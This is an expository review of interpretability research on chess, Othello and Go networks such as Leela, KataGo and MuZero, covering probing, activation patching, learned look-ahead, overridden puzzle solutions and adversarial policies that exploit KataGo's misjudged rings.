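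The feature for squares that the rook defends is active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied its activity from g7 to h7 without changing the input, which made the pawn look defended. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.32%. Three features in layer 1 that help represent the attack on h7 shut off completely, and the feature in layer 13 for squares where the queen or rook can give check weakened by 31.5% there.

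Changing one fact therefore changed the features that depend on it and then the choice of move. In a related experiment with an even larger effect, the researchers silenced the feature that marks White's pawn on g2, and the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board instead raised it to 91.7%, so the feature seems to account for almost all of the pawn's influence on this choice.

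Other facts are harder to remove. Features in layers 1, 7 and 8 all encode the bishop's control of h7. Blocking the information from d3 in all three lowered the probability of mate only from 28.75% to 23.35%, but pushing the three features strongly in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.7%. If deleting one feature doesn't change the move, the network may still be using the fact from elsewhere.

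All of these interventions changed board facts and measured the effect on a move. Changing the value of checkmate while leaving the facts alone would test more directly whether the goal is separate, but none of them did this. The worked example also leaves the two value features unchanged, so it doesn't show whether they affect the move or only the value head, which takes its input from the same trunk.

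### Different features for rival moves

In a larger set of positions, Lin and colleagues compared the network's two most probable moves. For each move, they found the 100 features with the most influence on its probability, then divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. Randomly chosen sets would overlap by 0.17%. The overlap was 1.63% when the network gave one move a much higher probability than the other, and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

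The network therefore seems to work on rival moves largely in parallel. If it first computed one small set of facts and then applied a separate scoring rule to every move, the feature sets for different moves would probably overlap more. But the comparison leaves out features that weakly influence many moves, which could include a general evaluation of the position. It also covers only the policy, and a feature that makes the whole position look better might hardly change which move is best.

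The position of the features also reflects the design of the output. In deeper layers, the features that affect a move are increasingly concentrated on its starting and ending squares. Leela's policy head scores pairs of squares, so it uses the information at those locations. Some of the late layers' organisation may therefore have little to do with the difference between facts and values.

### Networks trained to predict moves

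A network can learn the state of the board without being trained to win. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, written as squares such as "C5", and learned to predict the next one. Because the moves were random, knowing which positions are good would not have helped it predict them.

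The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers removed all games with one of the four first moves from the training data, the error rate rose to 0.02%, so the model could not have been relying on memorised games. A probe with one hidden layer read the contents of a square with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then changed the model's internal activity so that the probe reported a disc of the other colour on one square. The model's predictions mostly switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position instead of 2.68. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this work a compelling example of an internal model of something external.

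Early linear probes on Othello-GPT failed, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the labels. The probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but the model represents discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. The direction that corresponds to black on one turn corresponds to white on the next, so no single direction works for both turns. With the labels "mine" and "yours", linear accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A probe for a goal or a value could also fail because of its labels.

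Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct set of legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the complete board could. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so the model probably uses the board together with some shortcuts.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on games by expert players. For the model trained on random games, the squares that most affected a prediction were nearly always those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered to the model trained on expert games, as one would expect if good moves depend on more of the position. The two models had the same design and neither was rewarded for winning, but the second model's predictions reflected some evaluation because it learned from expert games.

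Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model usually called Chess-GPT to predict the next character in records of 16 million games between people. Linear probes identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen then erased from the model's activity a piece that it was about to move. This raised the share of its moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Before the change, the illegal moves were mostly moves of the missing piece.

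Chess-GPT also learned how strong the players were, since weak and strong players continue the same position differently. The board was easiest to read about three quarters of the way through the 16 layers, and the players' strength was easiest to read in the last one. Karvonen subtracted the average activity in games by weak players from that in games by strong players, and added or subtracted the difference during play:

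| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The figures are the share of games the model won against Stockfish's lowest level. More than 98% of its moves remained legal in every case, so the change affected its playing strength much more than its knowledge of the rules. This is the clearest separation in any of these networks between knowing the board and choosing good moves. But the direction represents a fact about the players, and subtracting it makes the model imitate people who are trying to win but play badly. A model with the opposite goal would try to lose, which takes skill when the opponent is also trying to lose.

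The board state can be decoded from the activations of Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, even though neither was trained to win. Finding the board in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence about how the network stores its goal. These two models also can't be used to test whether training to win makes a network discard facts that don't help it win.

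## Look-ahead in Leela and the moves it overrides

An engine's search looks ahead by playing out moves according to the rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network does some of this look-ahead internally, in a single run on the current position. They found that on hard puzzles the network represents a move the player will make later, and that its choice of the current move depends on that representation.

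### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues studied a 15-layer Leela transformer older than BT4. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a record of the best play that follows. In one puzzle, White's first move is knight to g6, Black's reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's follow-up is rook to h4, which is checkmate.

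A network can solve many puzzles with rules of thumb. To remove those puzzles, the researchers used a much weaker Leela network and discarded every puzzle in which it gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%. They also required the strong network to give each of those moves at least 50%, because they wouldn't know which line to look for inside a network that failed the puzzle. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them the first move and the reply end on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The results therefore apply mainly to sacrifices, and most of the effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

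### A square that matters two moves early

Activation patching needs a second position for comparison. The researchers tried small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, and looked for one that sharply lowered the strong network's rating of the first move but hardly changed the weak network's rating. A change like this probably matters for reasons that rules of thumb don't cover. The researchers then ran the strong network on the original puzzle and replaced its activity on one square, in one layer, with its activity from the altered position.

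They measured the damage by the fall in the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. In the early layers the altered square mattered most, since the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers the first move's destination mattered most, because the policy head scores a move from its starting and ending squares. But in the middle layers the follow-up's destination (h4 in the example) also became important. Overwriting that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among all the other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

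Information on h4 has to reach g6 to affect the choice of the knight move. Each layer has 24 attention heads working in parallel. Each head has its own table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, which set how much information every square receives from every other. In head 12 of layer 12, one entry controls how much the first move's destination receives from the follow-up's destination. Setting that entry to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

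Other heads follow the moves of one kind of piece. Out of 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the follow-up is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what a rook on its new square would attack. To test this, they blocked information leaving that square in the heads for the piece making the follow-up. In puzzles whose lines continue beyond the follow-up, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to apply part of its world model, how a rook moves, to a position that isn't on the board yet.

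Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the follow-up's destination from the network's activity and the first move's destination. The probe was right 92% of the time when it read activity after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

The probe finds the best follow-up from among the legal ones. White's rook has other legal moves after the pawn takes on g6, and picking out the move to h4 takes some judgement of where each one leads. Look-ahead in this network therefore combines knowledge of how pieces move with evaluation. Both the policy head and the value head use it, since the researchers got much the same results when they measured the effects of their changes on the value head's estimated chance of winning instead of on the policy.

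### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and the seventh seems to be near the limit. Head 12 in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves when they fitted the same pattern, in which a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there, and the next move is to a different square. The head appears to respond to the pattern wherever it occurs in the line.

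Jenner and colleagues had looked for only one line of play at a time. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines and overwrote the network's activations on squares from one of them. Doing this to the destination square of the follow-up move often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so the network probably compares the two lines. Cruz cautions that these methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, a problem that also arises for networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

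Cruz also found that head 12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while head 17, in the same layer, was more active in other lines. This might mean that the network predicts moves differently depending on how much the outcome is worth. But checkmate is also a particular arrangement of pieces, so the heads may instead specialise in different kinds of position.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

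Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network on puzzles it gets wrong. They used the logit lens, which reads a policy from every layer by zeroing out what later layers would add and passing the result through the ordinary policy head.

The policy head was trained on the last layer's activity, so its readings from earlier layers could have been meaningless. To check, the researchers had the layers' policies play each other. Playing strength rose from 609 Elo after the first layer (layer 0) to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the output.

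In many puzzles, the right move had the highest probability after some layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They filtered for difficulty in nearly the same way as Jenner and colleagues, and kept only puzzles where the network gave the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In some puzzles, four other Leela networks also ranked the right move first after some layer but not at the output.

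In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by taking on f1 with the queen, which White then captures:

| Policy read after | Queen takes f1 (mates) | Queen takes h2 (loses) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

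After layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, so the high figure there comes from a general preference for captures, not from calculating the mate. The winning capture becomes clearly more probable than the losing one in layer 12, which contains the head that carries information back from the follow-up. A quiet retreat has replaced the winning capture two layers later.

The same change happens across the whole set. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in nearly half. Most of the right moves are checks or captures, but in 68.3% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. The last feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, seems to cause most of the forgetting, because the network still solved 63.4% of the puzzles just before it.

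### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Early layers favour captures and checks, so a forcing move can rank first for a while by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The destination square of the follow-up move again mattered in the middle and late layers, and a probe identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the example above, setting the one entry in head 12 to zero lowered the final probability of the queen sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%.

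Using their patching test, they found look-ahead in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. To see whether the midway solutions depended on it, they selected 2,068 of these puzzles in which the right move still led after layer 13. They cut the entry in head 12 and a similar one in layer 13 that partly backs it up. The right move lost its lead in 44.4% of the puzzles, compared with 7.5% when they cut other strong entries in the same two heads.

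So look-ahead is mostly intact, but these results don't show that it found every midway solution, because the right move kept its lead after both cuts in more than half of the 2,068 puzzles. The researchers point out that the information may have travelled by another route. The network may also have favoured the move for a simpler reason.

### The late shift towards safe moves

To find out what replaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer favours. Like McGrath and colleagues, they used terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as the safety of the player's own king. For a term $c$ and layer $\ell$, they calculated

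$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change in the term when the player makes that move. Suppose one move improves king safety by 20 points and another worsens it by 40. A layer that gives each move 50% scores −10, and a layer that gives the safer move 90% scores +14.

In 10,000 positions from games between computers, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and their preference for making threats and exposing the opponent's king declined. Playing strength rises steeply in the same layers, so this shift may well help the network play ordinary chess well. Lin and colleagues' example of a mate that BT4 underrated may be related, since the network seems to have given a defence too much weight.

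Steering tests whether the shift causes the errors. For each term, the researchers found the direction $\hat v$ in which a small change to a layer's activity most increases the final policy's score on that term. They then replaced the activity $h$ on every square with

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v$$

where $\bar n$ is the average length of the activity in that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The best setting made the network care less about the opponent's threats, with $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13. On 10,000 general puzzles it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. On forgotten puzzles that had played no part in choosing the setting, it recovered 71.7%. Random directions helped far less.

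This is good evidence that a tendency towards safe moves contributes to the errors. However, in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so simply favouring such moves would also solve many of them. Sandmann and colleagues found that directions more closely tied to these types of move tended to work somewhat better, but the direction for the opponent's threats worked better than that link would predict. Steering with it also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without steering. Those puzzles had no solution from a middle layer to recover, so steering probably does more than undo the override.

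The result also does not establish that the tendency is located in its own part of the network. Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king worked almost as well. With this steering, the right move gained most of its extra probability in the final layer, 12 layers after the intervention.

### What training would have asked for

Leela's policy head learns from a search, as AlphaZero's does. If the search itself avoided these sacrifices, the network would be doing exactly what training had taught it. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on every puzzle with its original settings:

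| Average or median over puzzles | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search visits to the right move (average) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Probability of the right move after layer 13 (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Probability of the right move at the output (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Value head's chance of a win in the puzzle position (average) | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Value head's chance of a win after the right move (average) | 75.6% | 88.6% |

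The search gave the right move the most visits in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles, so the training objective did not favor the error. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in training, and that the network applies a heuristic that works well in the positions that did. Consistent with this explanation, the last layer makes the right move less likely in forgotten puzzles and more likely in solved ones.

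In actual play, search corrects most of the errors. The engine found the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it could search 8 positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. A version that took its policy from layer 13 found the right move in 75.3% with 8 positions. A wrong policy mainly delays the search, as in the endgames that Haque studied.

### The disagreement between policy and value

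In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the policy's top move. To make this comparison, the researchers used the rules of chess to play each move and then ran the network again on the new position. The value head was rating boards on which the sacrifice had already happened, while the policy head was rating moves from the board before it. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that one part of the network has the answer and another part fails to use it.

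When both heads work from the same board, they roughly agree. In the queen sacrifice example, the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the move and 99.8% after it. Over all forgotten puzzles, the average before the move is 21.6%. Sandmann and colleagues compared this with the value that the network's own policy implies:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,V(s \to m)$$

Here $V(s \to m)$ is the value head's estimate of the player's chance of winning after move $m$. The sum averages 23.0%, close to the direct reading. Over half of it comes from the right move, which the policy still gives an average probability of 16.9%. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that there is "no same-input contradiction between the two heads". The 97% figure therefore does not show that the network produces two opposite verdicts in a single run.

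The agreement also means that the value head is wrong and that both heads underrate the same positions. The value head learned from games in which a search chose the moves, and a search would nearly always find the sacrifice. If the search played the right move about 93% of the time and won 75.6% of those games, its chance of winning would be roughly 70%, not 21.6%.

### Preference or competing predictions

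One could read these results as a separation of knowledge from preference, in which the middle layers identify the sacrifice as winning and the last layers override it because of a bias toward safe moves. The look-ahead tests support this reading. So does steering, which changed the chosen move in most forgotten puzzles, while the network failed only about 1.5% of the general puzzles it had solved before. If this reading is right, someone could change the network's preferences and leave most of its knowledge in place.

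On the rival reading, both influences are predictions. The policy head has to predict which move a search will visit most. Look-ahead provides evidence for the queen sacrifice, but giving up a queen usually loses, which is evidence against it. The network combines the two and gives too much weight to the general rule. A person who wants to win can make the same kind of mistake by doubting a surprising calculation because such ideas usually fail.

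The rival reading fits the evidence better. The training search would have chosen the sacrifice, and the value head, which predicts results, also underrates the position. If the network had correctly predicted a win and was only biased against the sacrifice needed to get it, we would expect a higher value. Sandmann and colleagues call the tendency "safety priors", which also suggests an expectation learned from typical positions more than a separate aim.

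Steering could help to decide between the two readings, because a change at layer 13 reaches both heads. If steering raised the value head's estimate of the chance of winning in the puzzle position along with the probability of the sacrifice, it would have changed a prediction. If the estimate stayed near 21.6%, steering would have changed only the choice of move. Sandmann and colleagues measured only the moves.

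A preference for safety, even if confirmed, would be distinct from the goal of winning, because safe moves are usually a means to that goal, like the queen's nine points in Shannon's formula. The steered network still plays for checkmate, and does so more often in these puzzles.

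## Gaps in what Go networks know

Wrong predictions are easier to tell from wrong preferences in Go than in Leela's overridden sacrifices. A group of stones either can escape capture or it can't, so researchers can check whether a network has that fact right before measuring how much weight the network gives it. A network that treats a doomed group as safe lacks knowledge, while one that correctly predicts the capture but gives too little weight to the loss has a wrong preference.

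Programs that solve Go problems seem to have faults in both knowledge and evaluation. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested such programs on seven problems from a book by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. The programs misjudged rare patterns, which is a gap in knowledge. They also tended to save their stones by the most direct route, whereas a human player would look for a way that keeps more territory. Better knowledge of patterns would not fix this, because the programs are pursuing a different aim.

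### Liberties, life and ladders

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group with one liberty is in atari. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is alive, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

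In a ladder, the attacker puts a group in atari, the defender adds a stone to gain a liberty, and the attacker puts the group in atari again. The sequence repeats diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge and dies. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, stands in the way, the group connects to it and escapes, usually leaving the attacker badly overextended. The ladder breaker can be on the far side of the board.

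### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. Its network's input shows the stones, the recent history and whose turn it is, but does not mark ladders. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. The policy head typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

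Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker and pasted in activations from the boards with one. Patching channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full drop in log probability, which would lower a probability of 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next best channel produced 15.7% of the drop. The patch replaced 1,805 of about 3.7 million activation values.

Information can cross only two points of the board per layer. In Du's example, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder, and channel 118 shows a clear difference by then. Du concludes that the network uses simple heuristics and does not play the ladder out internally. The channels that appeared to trace the ladder's path did not affect the move.

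Channel 118 seems to encode a fact about stones along a diagonal, with later layers determining whether that fact matters. Du describes the channel as the network's judgement of the ladder, but in another test, moving one black stone so that there was no ladder changed the policy completely and left the channel almost the same.

Early layers have almost no direct effect on the policy head, so the information reaches it through many channels in the middle and late layers. The policy head mixes the last layer's channels into two grids that already resemble the final policy, then mostly copies them. The value head mixes the same channels into one grid and reads it in two offset checkerboard patterns, one that raises the estimate and one that lowers it. Du measured the patch's effect only on the policy, so we don't know whether it also changes the predicted winner.

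Leela Zero was much less accurate at judging ladders that started out shorter or longer than usual. Du thinks the long ones are hard because players almost never play ladders out, so training contains few of them. Examining channel 118 on those boards would show whether the network lacks the information or later layers misuse it. KataGo avoids the problem because ordinary code reads the ladders and counts liberties, and the network receives the results as input.

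### A ring of stones that looks safe

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

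The adversary places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually has an easy way to save the ring, which a player with a few months' experience might find. Instead, it plays elsewhere until the ring can't escape. The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs.

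| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy head only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary searched 600 positions per move in these games. KataGo is already well above the best humans when it searches 4,096 per move. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

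To find out what KataGo was getting wrong, Wang and colleagues compared positions in which a tiny change completes or breaks the ring. In one pair, they changed the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. This altered the score by at most one point and did not affect any group's liberties or chances of survival, or the best next moves. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. If KataGo only gave too little weight to losing a large group, it should underrate the danger on both boards. The error depends on whether the ring is closed, so the network seems to misjudge whether the group is alive.

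Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on the two boards. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels changed when KataGo later trained on ring positions, and they showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken on both boards. Wang and colleagues did not patch these channels, so the differences may be a result of the error rather than its cause.

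David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts some things more than once. Each layer passes information between neighbouring points, so information can travel around a ring and return to where it started. In a comment on Du's article, Wu argues that the network is probably overcounting eyes rather than liberties. A group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, while a group with many liberties can still die, so counting part of an eye several times would explain KataGo's high confidence. Eyes are also the better candidate because KataGo's input already includes liberty counts.

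Training does little to push the network toward a better method. A comment in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games, and that handling them correctly would take up more of the network's capacity. Finding a concept inside a network also doesn't show that the network applies it correctly to rare shapes. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used probes to find traces of concepts such as atari in two Go policy networks, but a network can have a usable concept of atari and still misapply it to a group that loops around half the board.

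### Three defences

If the network lacks knowledge, training it on relevant examples should help. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of training games from hand-picked ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary to beat the updated KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional trunk with a 16-layer transformer and trained the new network by self-play.

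| Defended network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 positions per move | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 (ring positions) | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 (ring positions for longer) | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | | 78% |

Each network faced different adversaries, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. But each round of training worked against the attack it targeted. When KataGo searched at least 16 positions, it usually beat the adversary it had just trained against, and the final version beat all the earlier adversaries. That version was about 107 Elo weaker in ordinary play but still far above human level, so training had corrected some of its knowledge without much loss of skill.

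Yet the last adversary won by changing the size and shape of the group inside the ring. A human would recognize the same trick and find it no harder to stop. KataGo seems to have learned the status of particular kinds of ring rather than a general method for judging rings. Missing knowledge explains this better than wrong weighing, because a single correction to the weight KataGo gives to large groups should have helped with every ring.

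The transformer result counts against one version of Wu's explanation. Distant points can exchange information directly in a transformer, so convolution can't be the whole cause. The transformer lost 2.5% of its games against the original adversary, which had never trained against it, and it misjudged a ring on a board of only 11×11. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolution with a transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues, this network handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which should allow a test with a stronger network.

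Large groups also cause trouble for a language-based Go agent. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested the agent on 1,000 pairs of positions in which the same move gives atari in one position but not the other. The agent got both right in only 14.6% of pairs and answered "atari" for both in 58.1%. Its accuracy fell as groups got larger. It apparently responds to the look of a group that is short of liberties without reliably counting the liberties.

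### Do the outputs fail together?

If KataGo's outputs draw on the same stored facts, misreading a group should affect all of them. An earlier adversary scattered stones in KataGo's territory that KataGo could have captured, but KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under the rules in use the territory did not count for KataGo.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, in which KataGo played without search and lost 247. After KataGo's last move, its value output put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and its score output predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86 points. The policy, value and score outputs were consistent with each other and all wrong. A version that could not pass too early lost none of 1,600 games, so the mistake was about when the game could safely end.

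In the ring games, the policy does not respond to the threat to the ring, and the value stays above 99%. If the heads share one record of which groups are alive, KataGo's ownership output should also assign the doomed ring to KataGo. Wang and colleagues report moves, values and scores, but an ownership map would be a more direct test because it shows whether each stone is predicted to survive.

However, two separate networks could also fail together, because the policy learns from searches that the value guides, and both learn from games with few large rings. Better evidence for shared knowledge comes from an older network that Wu describes in a comment on Du's article. It learned only to predict human moves, with no training on results, yet one of its layers contained something very like a map of each player's territory, which a value head would need.

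Programs with the same gap in knowledge may also get different results because they choose moves differently. As the adversary improved against newer versions of KataGo, it began to lose to a much older one. The Go expert on the team studied the games and concluded that the old network probably didn't judge the groups any better. It made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. Wu found the same misjudgement in four independently trained programs and suspects that programs that put more weight on maximising their score are easier to trap, because they leave more of the opponent's moves unanswered. Neither explanation is based on measurements of the heads.

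An attack that doesn't use rings may exploit another gap. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't capture one back, because the recapture would repeat an earlier position. The network's input marks moves forbidden for this reason, but only on the current board, so KataGo would have to predict the ban. Failing to predict it can't fully explain the mistake, since sacrificing the two stones would gain nothing even if the recapture were legal. The policy seems to have a tendency to make this bad sacrifice as well as a gap in its knowledge.

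### Which errors search repairs

KataGo's search uses the exact rules, so once it plays out the capture, the network evaluates a board without the misleading ring. Every position before that still gets the wrong value, so the search finds the danger only if enough of the lines it explores reach the capture.

Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost while searching 1,600 positions per move and went back to the last point in each where it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten when it searched 5,000 positions, in five with 50,000, in seven with 250,000 and in eight with 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost while searching 1 million positions per move, it still chose a losing move after searching 1 billion.

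These traps are not especially deep. In the games KataGo lost with 10 million positions per move, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. The greater problem is where the search looks. In the formula that guides AlphaGo Zero's search, moves that seem equally good receive visits in proportion to their policy probabilities. Suppose the network gives each of the attacker's moves a probability of 1% and predicts every reply correctly:

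| Attacker's moves needed | Share of visits that follow them | Visits out of 500,000 | Visits out of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.005 | 10 |

An ordinary search can find two such moves. With four, only ten in a billion visits reach the end, and these barely change an average that otherwise shows KataGo winning. These figures are only a rough guide, because a real search would shift towards the capture once some visits found it. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* similarly suggests that the network's low values for the crucial moves may keep the search from finding the disaster. Leela's overridden chess solutions are easier to recover because the policy still gives the right first move a fair probability and the win is often a short forced mate.

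Ladders are hard for another reason. Each side has only one sensible move at a time, but the sequence can last dozens of moves. Programs without a ladder reader make mistakes even when they search thousands of positions.

Search can also correct the network if rings appear in training. When a search reaches the capture, the next network is trained on the result and learns to recognise the danger a few moves earlier. The next search can then stop at those earlier positions and still get the right answer. A post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, named after the Go expert on Wang's team, says that this learning has to "propagate backward" over successive networks, and that in the meantime an attacker can probably still win by making the capture inevitable long before it happens.

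## Learned models trained for one goal or many

KataGo's search can correct its network because ordinary code applies the exact rules to every move it tries. MuZero, a later program from the company behind AlphaZero, searches without the rules and has to learn what follows from a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes training it on three board games and 57 Atari video games. MuZero is trained to predict only rewards, results and good moves, so its learned model may leave out facts that another goal would need.

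### Encode, step forward, predict

MuZero consists of three learned functions. The encoder $h$ turns the observations so far, such as the current and earlier boards, into a set of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a move, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ reads move probabilities and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's two heads do:

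$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

Suppose the search considers a knight move, then a pawn capture, then a rook move. AlphaZero's program updates the board after each move and runs the network on each new board. MuZero encodes the real board once as a hidden state, then applies $g$ three times to get new hidden states, without updating a board.

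AlphaZero's search uses the rules at every step, whereas MuZero's is given only the legal moves in the position actually on the board. Deeper in the search, MuZero can try any move, but its network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same result.

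MuZero's network also learns the win condition. Unlike AlphaZero's search, MuZero's search always uses the network's prediction of the result, so the search contains no scoring rule to edit. The game still provides the result during training, but changing the game's scoring rule has no effect until the network trains on new results.

### What the loss asks for

To train MuZero, the program picks a position from a recorded game, encodes it, and feeds the next five moves that the players really made through $g$. After each step it compares the predictions with what happened:

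$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the actual reward, $z$ is the final result in a board game, and $\pi$ contains the move probabilities from the search. The functions $l^r$, $l^v$ and $l^p$ measure the errors, and the last term keeps the weights small.

No term in MuZero's loss compares the hidden state with the board. If $g$ drops a pawn from the hidden state, the loss rises only if the missing pawn makes a later prediction worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero can learn its own internal rules, as long as they help it plan accurately.

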